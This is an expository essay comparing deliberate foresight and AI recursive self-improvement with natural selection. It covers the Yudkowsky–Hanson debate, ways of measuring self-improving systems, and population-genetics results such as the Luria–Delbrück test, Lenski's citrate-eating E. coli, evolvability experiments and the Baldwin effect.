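# Can foresight recursively improve a mind's own choices? Deliberate selection compared with evolution

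## What is being compared, and what would count as recursive improvement

Natural selection and deliberate choice both produce things that look well made for a purpose. Natural selection does it through differences in which variants survive and reproduce. People do it mostly by predicting which ideas would fail. They can also use this foresight to change how they reason, for instance by learning statistics, and some computer programs now edit their own code with the aim of performing better. Such changes count as recursive self-improvement when they also make the person or program better at producing further changes.

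In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) compared natural selection with human foresight. In natural selection, he wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator". For example, a thicker coat is tested only when a fox has one and goes through a winter. People can run "what-if's" in their heads, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He offered this as an analogy and gave no measurement to support the figure. Even if the figure is right, a person could solve problems a thousand times faster than natural selection for a whole lifetime without getting any faster. Vinge was leading up to I. J. Good's hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines set off a rapid runaway. That hypothesis also requires the search itself to improve.

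### Trying things and foreseeing them

Suppose two people have to get a sofa through a narrow door. Each way of turning it is an option, meaning one of the alternatives open to them. They could try it upright, back out when it hits the frame, and then try it on its side. Even this is a selection process, meaning any process that generates alternatives and keeps some of them by a criterion. Here the criterion is that the sofa gets inside without damaging the door frame. A selection process doesn't require a mind, so natural selection is one too, with heritable variants as the options and the number of descendants as the criterion.

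The movers could instead stop on the landing and think. Each of them has a rough idea of how deep the seat is and how far the sofa will tilt before the legs catch. That is a model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action. Foresight is choosing among options by their predicted consequences, before trying any of them in the world. It is still selection, because the movers still have bad ideas and reject most of them, but rejecting one now takes a few seconds and doesn't damage the plaster. However, the model can be wrong. If nobody remembered the radiator behind the door, the movers will predict that the sofa fits, and it will get stuck. Pushing the sofa doesn't have this weakness, because it tests each idea in the real hallway.

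Someone who moves furniture for a living may do neither. She sees a narrow door, stands the sofa on its end and hooks it round the frame, as she has done a hundred times. She is following a policy, which is a rule, habit or network that maps a situation to a choice without fresh search. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own practice, uses "policy" and "world model" in much the same way. A robot's policy turns camera and sensor readings into the next motor command, and its world model predicts, for example, whether a light touch on an object will become a stable hold.

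Testing options in the mind can save so much time because the result of one trial carries information about options nobody has tried. If a sofa jams because it is too deep for the door, the movers can rule out every other way of turning it that presents the same depth. *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains this through an invented dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for aeons and have just noticed the first humans. The sceptic objects that nobody can learn the fitness of a mutation without millions of real trials, so brains can hardly do much better than evolution. The other replies that brains can do better through abstraction. The speeds the two observers cite are guesses, but the mechanism is real enough. It doesn't help where the result of one trial carries no information about the others, because each option then has to be tried.

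### The object level and the meta level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, spent much of 2008 debating these matters with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they then shared. He distinguished between two levels. The object level consists of the things that a process selects, such as organisms, plans or designs. The meta level is the machinery that does the selecting, such as mutation and heredity, a brain, or a search program. In the sofa example, the ways of turning the sofa belong to the object level, while the movers' way of measuring, picturing and arguing belongs to the meta level.

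A process and what it produces can differ greatly in complexity, and either can be the more complex one. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the procedure "mutate, recombine, reproduce" that led to it. The human brain, by contrast, is more complicated than nearly anything it has designed.

Yudkowsky's historical claim was that both meta levels, natural selection and the human brain, have been almost entirely protected, meaning that their products change but they do not. Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, quotes the main passages before arguing against them. Natural selection acts on genes, but genes generally do not act on natural selection. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions: sexual recombination, which changed how variants arise, and, earlier, cells and DNA. How far such exceptions go is a question about evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce heritable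 variation that turns out to be adaptive. On the human side, Yudkowsky counted writing and science as changes to how people think that were large enough to shape history but had only shallow effects on the brain, since a physicist today has the same cortex as the first farmers.

A process with a protected meta level can still produce uneven output. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), Yudkowsky suggested how human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees. Modelling other members of the group led to better self-modelling, which led to language, then politics, then stronger selection for outwitting rivals. In this account, natural selection continued at its usual rate, but each adaptation happened to lie next to another good one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was a guess, since fossils do not settle the order of events. Even if the account is wrong, a sudden rush of better products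 can come from a lucky stretch of the search space, without any improvement in the process doing the searching.

Hanson disagreed that the meta level mattered as much as Yudkowsky claimed. He took Yudkowsky's theory to predict that the biggest accelerations in history came with new selection processes (natural selection itself, then brains with culture). The next biggest should have come with cells, sex, writing and science, and everything else should have mattered much less. But of five dramatic events in the fossil record, he found that perhaps two fitted the second group and none the first. The arrival of humans, farming and industry also changed growth rates by similar amounts, whereas the theory predicts that the arrival of humans should have changed them by far the most. Writing appeared at around the same time as farming, but few people could write and their writing did little to improve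 farming. Hanson thought accumulated skill with plants and animals was a more likely cause of the faster growth. He suspected that industry owed more to networks of specialists, which needed an economy of a certain size and density, than to a scientific way of thinking, which had come and gone in many places before.

Some of this evidence is thin. Hanson called the fossil record poor and said he did not know enough about the first humans to comment. He also granted that, other things equal, changes nearer the meta level are probably stronger. He disputes how much such changes explain, which leaves the claim that they have been rare largely unaffected. He also warned that a system may be fully able to alter its own meta level and still lack the wisdom to alter it usefully, which matters a good deal for machines.

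Which level a part belongs to also depends on how it is used. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot's world model in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. If the robot uses the model to plan a grasp, the model is part of how the robot acts. If the training software uses the same model to generate practice data, it is part of how the robot learns. So the kind of improvement depends on what the changed part does next, not on whether the change was made to the network's weights, a memory file or code. A mind or a robot therefore has at least two layers of machinery above its choices, one that makes the choices and another, the improver, that proposes changes to the system.

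### Four claims that run together

"The system improved itself" can mean that it chose better on some occasion, that it became a better chooser, that it became a better improver, or that its improvements compound. People shift between these meanings without noticing. To separate such claims, two separate reviews of robot learning, both from October 2026, arrange them in levels with a different test for each. Luo and colleagues' running example, a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp, can illustrate most of these meanings.

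Choosing better happens within a single attempt. The arm generates several candidate grasps, checks each one before moving, and takes the most promising. Han and colleagues cite RoboMonkey, a system that samples and verifies actions in this way. The chosen grasp may succeed where a hasty one would have failed, but if checking is all that happened, the arm will be no better at grasping after a reset than it was before.

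To become better at choosing, a system has to retain something from its experience. Luo and colleagues describe RECAP, a method for improving a robot's policy using experience on the job and human corrections. The robot can learn a new recovery movement, and later attempts then go better from the start. Han and colleagues require that the benefit appear in later, independent attempts, because a lucky run or longer deliberation can temporarily look like learning. Even a lasting gain of this kind can come from an unchanged training procedure.

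The step to a better improver is the one where the notation of Han and colleagues earns its keep. Let *x* be everything the learner has retained (policy, models, skills), φ the improver, and *D* the experience available in a given round *t*. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(φₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = *R*(φₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

The first line describes learning, in which the current improver uses experience to update the learner through an operation *U*. The second line describes revision of the improver through an operation *R*. In ordinary learning φ never changes, so only the first line applies. In ENPIRE, a system that both reviews discuss, coding agents use the results of robot experiments to modify the training software, so the second line also applies to some extent. *Hyperagents* (2026) takes the idea further in software by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that writes the next version into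 one editable program, so the agent that writes the changes can also be changed.

The revised improver could still be no better than the earlier one, or even worse. On Han and colleagues' scale, a system that revises its procedure and goes on using it reaches one level, and it reaches the next if the revised procedure produces larger gains. Showing that a system has reached the higher level requires what amounts to a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver get the same starting system and the same budget. The budgets must match because more resources improve almost anything. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself, although one that engineers a faster kind of memory might have.

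Luo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a better chooser is automatically a better improver, so success at a task, though much easier to measure, may not show how well a system improves. Two robots with similar success at a task can collect training data of very different value. A world model can get better at prediction yet give a policy less useful practice. When robots add data from their own unsupervised practice, the gains are often modest, level off, and sometimes reverse.

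Compounding asks for more again: the gains in the improver must themselves grow from round to round. Definitions differ here, and it pays to watch which one an author has in hand. Yampolskiy describes recursive self-improvement as getting "better at getting better", and then adds that a true case would in theory escape diminishing returns, with improvements becoming more substantial over time. That puts compounding into the definition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes over his classification but places the boundary of the strong kind at whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved, which a system could manage once and never again. (By its account no deployed system has convincingly got there.)

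A program can improve itself and still soon stop making gains, as Yampolskiy's example of a compiler shows. A compiler translates source code for the machine, and some compilers also make the code run faster. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, running such a compiler on itself might make it 20 per cent more efficient on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, with the gain soon falling to nothing. If each gain continued to be about 15 per cent of the one before, the total would level off at roughly 24 per cent.

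Yudkowsky's example of the opposite case was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. At 0.9994, a single fission would have started a chain that died out after about 1,700 fissions. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy to self-improvement is inexact. Uranium atoms are all alike, while a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. For a self-improving system, *k* could at best be an average over very different events.

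Still, a better improver is not yet evidence of compounding. In the reactor example, the two chains differ by little more than one per cent after ten generations, even though one of them will eventually stop. A single swap test can show that a later improver beats an earlier one, but finding out whether the gains are growing requires measuring at least two in succession and comparing them. Luo and colleagues describe a two-round experiment for robots that would test whether an improved improver helps to produce its own next improvement, and report that none of the physical studies they reviewed has isolated a gain due to recursion. The same caution applies where the improver is a whole research organisation of people, programs and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that such an organisation could improve recursively without any program rewriting itself, but says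 that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

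## How natural selection chooses without foresight

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. The steps are easiest to follow in bacteria, which reproduce by copying their DNA and splitting in two.

### One cycle, and the part chance plays

When a cell copies its DNA, it occasionally makes an error, called a mutation. Most mutations do harm or make no noticeable difference, and a few help. The daughter cell inherits the mutation and passes it on. If cells with the mutation leave on average 1 per cent more descendants than cells without it, the mutation has a selective advantage *s* of 0.01. While the mutants are rare, their share of the population tends to grow by about 1 per cent of itself each generation.

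In 1970 George Price published an equation that covers any trait and any pattern of inheritance. Let *z* be an individual's value for some trait and *w* its number of offspring, with a bar for the population average. The change in the average trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, and so includes mutation. Let *z* be 1 for mutants and 0 for everyone else, and suppose offspring are exact copies of their parents. The second term is then zero, and the mutants' share *p* changes by *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*). If half the population are mutants and *s* is 0.01, their share grows by about a quarter of a percentage point in one generation.

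The Price equation makes clear how little information natural selection uses. In it, *w* is the number of offspring in the present generation, and the equation has no term for what a variant might make possible ten generations later. The equation is true of any population by definition, so it is not evidence for anything.

The equation describes what happened to a whole population, but a new mutation starts in a single individual, which may simply be unlucky. Suppose each mutant leaves a random number of offspring with an average of 1 + *s*, following the Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of rare, independent events). With *s* at 0.01, more than a third of new mutants leave no offspring at all. Let π be the chance that a mutant's lineage survives for good. The lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its offspring do, which gives

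1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π)

For a small advantage, the solution is π ≈ 2*s*, so chance eliminates about 98 of every 100 new mutants that are 1 per cent better than their neighbours. The factor of 2 depends on how reproduction works. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) uses a model in which individuals divide and die at random moments. Luck plays a larger part in that model, and π is about *s*. In both models, a lineage that has reached roughly 1/*s* copies, or a hundred for a 1 per cent advantage, is fairly safe and grows steadily. Biologists then call the mutation established.

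### Whether mutations anticipate need

Natural selection would work even better if organisms tended to produce the mutations they needed. Whether bacteria did this was unresolved until 1943. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, the liquid clears as the cells die, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. Contact with the virus might have made a few cells resistant, or a few might have been resistant already. Testing the survivors can't show which happened, because their offspring are resistant in either case.

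Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures. If every cell has the same small chance of becoming immune when it meets the virus, similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations happen while the culture is still growing, the number of survivors depends on when they happen. A mutation at the last division produces one resistant cell, while one ten divisions earlier produces about a thousand. Most cultures should then have few resistant cells, and an occasional culture should have a great many.

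Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures of bacteria separately, starting each from so few cells that none was likely to be resistant, and then spread them on plates covered with virus. In one experiment, 87 cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant bacteria and a variance of 6,431, and 29 cultures had none. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, even one culture without resistant bacteria would have been extremely unlikely. Repeated samples from a single culture varied only as much as ordinary sampling predicts, so the plating method did not cause the variation between cultures.

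The empty cultures also provide an estimate of the mutation rate. If cultures have an average of *m* mutations each, a fraction e^(−*m*) should have none. A third of the cultures were empty, so *m* was about 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million cells, which gives a rate of roughly three mutations to resistance per billion divisions.

In nearly all the experiments, the number of resistant bacteria varied even more than the mutation hypothesis predicted, and Luria and Delbrück suggested that mutations might be more frequent in fast-growing cells. They claimed proof only for the case they had studied, which was sensible because some bacteria can store fragments of a virus's DNA and pass the resulting immunity to their offspring. *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) points out that the results might have been harder to interpret with another strain. The test shows that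 cells became resistant before they were exposed to the virus. It doesn't show that all mutations are equally likely, or that mutation rates stay fixed (they can themselves evolve).

### When the benefit takes two mutations

Suppose a population has a million asexual members, and a helpful mutation with an advantage of 0.01 occurs once in a million births. One such mutant appears per generation on average, and one in fifty escapes early loss. The mutation therefore takes about 50 generations on average to establish, then roughly another thousand to spread to half the population.

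Now suppose the same benefit requires two mutations, A and then B, and A alone reduces the number of descendants by 1 per cent. Selection works against A, so it will almost certainly never become common. But a lineage carrying A can pick up B before it dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) studies it as a model of how cancers evolve.

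The average wait follows in four steps:

1. One new A mutant appears per generation.
2. Its lineage shrinks by an average of 1 per cent per generation, so over its whole existence it has an average of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 members.
3. Each member has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a double mutant, so a double mutant appears about once in 10,000 generations.
4. One double mutant in fifty establishes, which makes the wait about 500,000 generations.

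With *N* for the population size, µ₀ and µ₁ for the two mutation rates, and δ for the cost of A, the formula is

τ ≈ δ/(2*N*µ₀µ₁*s*)

The version given by Weissman and colleagues lacks the 2, because of their lower chance of establishment, and so yields a million generations.

The formula holds only if A's fitness disadvantage, δ, is well above 2√(µ₁*s*), which is 0.0002 here. If the disadvantage is much smaller, a lineage dies out or succeeds before it makes any real difference. The population must also exceed about (1/δ) ln(δ²/µ₁*s*), or roughly 920 individuals, because in a smaller one A can take over the whole population by luck before B appears. It must also be smaller than δ/(µ₀µ₁), or ten billion, because above that size double mutants arise so often that their numbers grow almost predictably. A population of a million is well within these limits. Weissman and colleagues first derived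 the result for populations with far fewer than one new A mutant per generation, but for a harmful A they obtained the same formula when there are many more.

They also assumed an asexual population of constant size and, for the basic formula, a single route to the benefit. Extra routes shorten the wait. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) explain in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that sex can shorten the wait by bringing A and B together or lengthen it by separating them.

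So needing a second mutation, when the first is slightly harmful, makes the wait 10,000 times longer. If A were harmless, the wait would be only about 10,000 generations. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, it would be about 50 million generations. The wait depends on how well carriers of A reproduce before B arrives, and A's usefulness in combination with B doesn't help them do that. A planner who could predict the effect of the pair might accept the loss and go straight on to B.

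Populations sometimes bypass the nearest improvement, though. When the intermediate mutations are almost harmless, large populations can evolve improvements that require several mutations surprisingly quickly, and may do so even while simpler improvements are available. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models populations that can evolve either one immediately helpful mutation or a better pair whose first mutation is harmful. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to evolve the single mutation, even when it leads to a dead end. Larger and smaller populations evolve the better pair more often, because large ones produce more double mutants and small ones more easily lose useful mutations and keep harmful ones.

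### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Real innovations can take more than two steps, and biologists have watched one happen. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli*, which he and his colleagues have kept growing in a medium with a little glucose and plenty of citrate. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but around generation 31,000, cells in one population started to. After 30 years, that population was still the only one of the twelve to have done so (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

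The researchers had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from different points. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain and found no citrate users. They also restarted evolution from 270 clones taken at various dates. Thirteen of these clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced citrate users. Fluctuation tests, a method Luria and Delbrück invented, confirmed that the later cells were more likely to evolve citrate use, although the change was still extremely rare. Their general mutation rate had not risen, so something in the population's history had made this particular change more likely.

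Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones and divided the population's history into three stages. In the first, which they call potentiation, the population acquired at least two mutations that made the later change more likely. The decisive change came in the second stage. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication of a stretch of DNA placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

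When the researchers inserted this arrangement into prepared cells, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, and their growth was erratic even then. Because the experiment moves cells to fresh medium every day, they had little chance to use the ability. They still had an advantage of 1.0 per cent over cells without it, the same as in the worked example. Most new lineages with such a small advantage die out by chance.

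In the third stage, further mutations made the weak ability useful, partly by adding more copies of the new arrangement. Artificially adding many copies let a prepared cell grow on citrate about as well as cells from generation 33,000. According to National Geographic's *A new step in evolution* (2008), citrate users made up 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent a thousand generations later. They had nearly vanished by generation 33,000, but then took over within about 120 generations.

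At least one of the early mutations appears to have spread because it was immediately useful, not by tunnelling through a costly first step. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that a preparatory mutation in the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase helped cells grow on acetate before any of them could use citrate. Its later usefulness was incidental. The other preparatory mutations are less well understood. Selection can therefore assemble a trait that needs several parts without a long wait at each step if the parts have other uses, but nothing ensures that they do.

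### Proposed speed limits

Several theorists have tried to calculate how fast natural selection can go. J. B. S. Haldane (1957), in *The Cost of Natural Selection*, counted the deaths needed to replace one variant with another. In a simple asexual population where the better variant has advantage *s* and makes up a share *p*, a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) dies each generation for lack of it, while *p* grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/*p*, so the total number of deaths doesn't depend on *s*. Over the whole replacement, that total is ln(1/*p*₀) times the population size, where *p*₀ is the starting share. For a variant that starts as one in a million, it is about 14 times the population size.

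Replacing one gene variant with another typically takes about twice as many deaths from selection in organisms with two copies of each gene as in organisms with one. Haldane took 30 times the population size of a single generation as a representative total. If a species could withstand losing 10 per cent of its members to selection each generation, it would replace one gene variant about every 300 generations.

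The weak point in Haldane's argument is the assumption that each replacement needs its own deaths. In the late 1960s John Maynard Smith and others objected that one death can remove several inferior variants at once, for instance when animals compete for a limited number of places and those with the fewest good genes lose. Many species also produce far more young than can survive, so some of Haldane's selective deaths would take the place of deaths that were going to happen anyway.

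Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) expressed the cost of selection as information. In his account, a variant that spreads through the whole population adds log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, where *p*₀ is its starting frequency, so one that starts at one in a million adds about 20 bits. Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. The dispute over deaths also applies to this estimate. His method assigns more bits to a variant that started out rarer, even when the final DNA is identical.

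Robert Worden argued in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) that a species can gain at most a few bits per generation of the genetic information that affects its observable features, and usually a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. From this he concluded that human and chimpanzee brains differ by no more than 5 kilobytes of design information. But the physicist David MacKay, in his 2003 textbook on information theory, described a model with a far higher limit, in which many genes contribute separately to fitness, organisms reproduce sexually, and the fitter half of the offspring survive. Such a population can gain up to about the square root of its genome size in bits per generation, which is 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits.

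The limits differ so widely that I would not rely much on any particular number. Under all of them, the speed of natural selection depends on how organisms reproduce and how selection on different genes combines. A better eye or a thicker coat does not raise the limit unless it also changes one of these.

### What selection gains by having no model

Natural selection has no model that could be wrong, because variants succeed or fail in the real environment. A resistant bacterium is exposed to the actual virus, with all its chemistry. The duplication that led to citrate use could spread without anyone knowing how the transporter worked. But chance destroys most good mutations, and a variant that does well today may do badly after the environment changes.

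Natural selection also tests huge numbers of variants in parallel. The 87 cultures in Luria and Delbrück's experiment held about 21 billion cells between them, and one exposure to the virus revealed some 2,500 that were resistant. How long selection takes depends heavily on the organism. In the two-mutation example, the wait averages 500 billion births. At the pace of Lenski's experiment, roughly 2,000 generations a year, that would take 250 years. For an animal with a generation time of 20 years and the same population size and mutation rates, it would take ten million years.

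## How evolution has changed its own ability to evolve

Mutation rates, the mixing of genes through sex and the ways genes control one another are all partly heritable, so selection can change them and thereby change how fast a population adapts. Biologists disagree about whether selection ever favours such changes because they help later adaptation, or whether that help is only a side effect of traits that are useful now.

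### Why selection for better variation is difficult

If a bacterium has a broken gene for repairing copying errors, its descendants might mutate a hundred times as often as their neighbours. Most of the extra mutations that have any effect are harmful, so these cells do slightly worse on average. But if one of them acquires a useful mutation, it multiplies, and the broken repair gene spreads along with the useful mutation because both are in the same DNA. The population ends up with a higher mutation rate, although selection favoured only the useful mutation. In a sexual species, the broken gene rarely spreads this way for long, because recombination soon separates it from the useful mutation.

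Sceptics think much of evolvability arises in roughly this way. Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy argued in 2006 that it could be largely a by-product of selection on individuals. A year later the geneticist Michael Lynch argued that the genome features credited with making organisms evolvable could have arisen through mutation and chance. Timing is one difficulty for the opposite view. Suppose a variant leaves its carriers with 1 per cent fewer descendants each generation but helps with a challenge that comes every 500 generations. By the time the challenge comes, the variant's share of the population will have fallen to less than a hundredth of what it was.

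Selection between whole lineages can sometimes overcome this. If several separate lineages repeatedly face the same challenge, and the survivors replace those that fail, lineages that reliably produce the mutation they need will tend to outlast the rest. This requires the challenge to recur, the lineages to stay separate for long enough, and the better kind of variation to reduce individuals' fitness only slightly in the meantime.

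### Bacteria that had to keep changing back

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey created these conditions in the laboratory using *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can mutate back and forth between two forms. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of still broth. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists, but it uses up the oxygen in the broth, which again favours cells that can settle at the surface.

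Each lineage began in a glass vial with the mat-building form. After six days the researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the other form. If they found any, they used one to start a fresh vial and gave it three days to produce mat-builders again. Because they carried over only one colony of the new form, each switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce the required form, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

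The researchers ran four populations of eight lineages each. In two of them, a lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and the genome-wide mutation rate rose about 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. A third population died out at the 48th switch, when all its lineages failed. The fourth completed 80 switches with no rise in its genome-wide mutation rate, and by the end all eight lineages descended from a single successful one.

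Barnett and colleagues sequenced hundreds of samples from this fourth population and found 548 mutations in 84 genes. Early switches involved many different genes, and some mutations were dead ends because later mutations could hardly undo them. Over time most switches came to involve one regulatory gene, which prevents the cells from making a mat unless it is broken. This gene accounted for 306 of the 520 switches they traced.

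In 186 of those 306 switches, the cell had gained or lost copies of the same seven letters of DNA, GGTGCCC. This happens when the two strands of DNA separate during copying and pair up again slightly out of place. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters change how the rest of the gene is read and disable it. Losing those seven letters repairs it. Gaining two more copies also repairs it, because the total is then 21 extra letters, a multiple of three.

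Extra copies of the sequence make further slips more likely. Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells with any other mutation. In a strain with six copies, this kind of mutation happened in this gene more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. Once lineages commonly switched by gaining or losing copies, the share that went extinct at each switch fell from 26 per cent to 10 per cent. If every switch carried the same independent risk, a lineage's chance of surviving ten in a row would have risen from about 5 per cent to 35 per cent.

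The first duplication had become more likely over time. By the 41st switch the gene had gone through 24 mutations, some of which weakened its protein. Later mutations made up for this by making the gene more active, until it was 30 times as active as in the ancestor. Greater activity makes a gene more prone to copying slips, and the rate of slips had tripled before the successful lineage had any extra copies. Each of these mutations had spread because it produced the form the cell needed at the time, so the usual objection that evolvability brings a disadvantage now and a benefit later didn't apply.

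Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they enforced selection between lineages far more strictly than nature usually does. They suggest that bacteria facing an immune system come closest to this, since they must keep changing their surface to survive. Many such bacteria have similar repeats in the relevant genes. But only one of the four populations evolved the local mechanism, and the two whose repair genes broke fit the sceptics' account fairly well.

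### Repeated pasts and apparent foresight

The Max Planck Society claimed in its press release *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) that the results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The researchers' institute added in *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) that natural selection "enables organisms to anticipate and adapt to future environmental changes". Rainey was more careful in the same release, referring only to "what appears to be 'foresight'".

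Barnett and colleagues call natural selection a blind process and attribute the apparent foresight to the repeated challenges the lineages had already survived. The repeats slip at random, whether or not the next vial requires a switch, and they became common because lineages without them died out more often. There is no reason to think that repeats in this gene would have helped much if the researchers had suddenly required an unrelated third form.

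### What sex adds to selection

Sex changed how selection works. MacKay calculated how much difference it could make, using the same model that gave the high speed limit described earlier. In this model, each of *G* positions in the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. If fitness follows a bell curve, keeping only the fitter half of the young raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the population improves faster when the young differ more in fitness.

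Without sex, new mutations have to keep supplying the differences that selection acts on. In a fairly well-adapted population, though, most mutations turn a right position in the genome into a wrong one. A higher mutation rate therefore increases variation but lowers the population's average fitness before selection. Even at the best mutation rate, the population gains less than one right position per generation for most of its rise in fitness.

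With sex, each young inherits some positions from one parent and the rest from the other. This shuffling creates differences without lowering the average. If a fraction *f* of positions are right, MacKay's result for the gain per generation is

Δ*F* ≈ 0.6√(*Gf*(1 − *f*))

where *F* is the average number of right positions. With 100 million positions, half of them right, the population gains about 3,000 per generation. It would get all of them right in about 25,000 generations, while an asexual population would need on the order of 100 million.

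That is an enormous gain from one change at the meta level, but the model is especially favorable to sex because every position helps independently of the others. In a postscript to *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) notes that his much lower limit already allows for sexual reproduction. Yudkowsky also claimed, in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that mammals can gain at most one bit per generation even with sex, though he was repeating what others had told him. Sex could still make evolution faster without raising the limit, because evolution can run slower than its limit.

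Experiments support the direction of MacKay's result, if not its size. In *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, Peabody, Li and Kao (2017) used a strain of bacteria that can exchange genes continuously. Populations with both this ability and a raised mutation rate adapted better than all the others. The researchers also found one mating that combined two helpful mutations in a fitter descendant. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that harmful mutations can spread through asexual yeast populations when they share a genome with very helpful ones. Recombination separates them, and selection can then remove the harmful ones.

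### How learning can help selection find a combination

Shuffling is less helpful when a combination of genes is useless until it is complete. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million wiring patterns brings any benefit. An organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so selection can't favour getting closer. Even an organism with the right pattern would usually fail to pass it on, because mating would break it up.

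The two computer scientists then let the organisms learn. A gene can now specify that a connection is present or absent, or leave it undecided. At the start, half of the genes leave the connection undecided, a quarter specify that it is present, and a quarter specify that it is absent. Each of the 1,000 organisms makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, stopping if it finds the right pattern. An organism that succeeds almost at once is about 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never succeeds. Offspring inherit their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned.

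About three of the first thousand organisms will have no wrong gene, since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003. These organisms have 13 undecided connections on average, and roughly one in six of them will find the pattern in time. A successful learner should therefore appear about once every two generations, even before selection has any effect.

Its descendants then differ in how many guesses they need. An organism with ten undecided connections and the rest correct needs about 1,000 guesses on average, and one with nine needs about 500. Every additional correct gene halves the search, so selection can favor organisms that have more of them. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes it as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

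The benefit of fixing another connection in the genes shrinks as fewer are left to learn. An organism with three undecided connections needs only about eight of its 1,000 allowed guesses to find the right settings, so selection only weakly favors fixing them. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, the last few connections were under very little pressure to become fixed.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning. With learning, 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million per generation, about as many as there are patterns. Most of the saving comes from replacing births with guesses, which are far quicker and use less energy. The model assumes that an organism can recognise the right pattern when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect is of little interest if partial combinations are already useful in nature. How often they are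 is hard to establish from single cases such as the bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had at least one preparatory mutation that was useful on its own.

### Evolution compared with learning

In the Baldwin effect, learning by individual organisms aids evolution. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution itself can learn, in the sense that past selection affects which variants arise later. They rely on formal results that link evolution to models of learning, and they think these results might explain how evolvability evolves.

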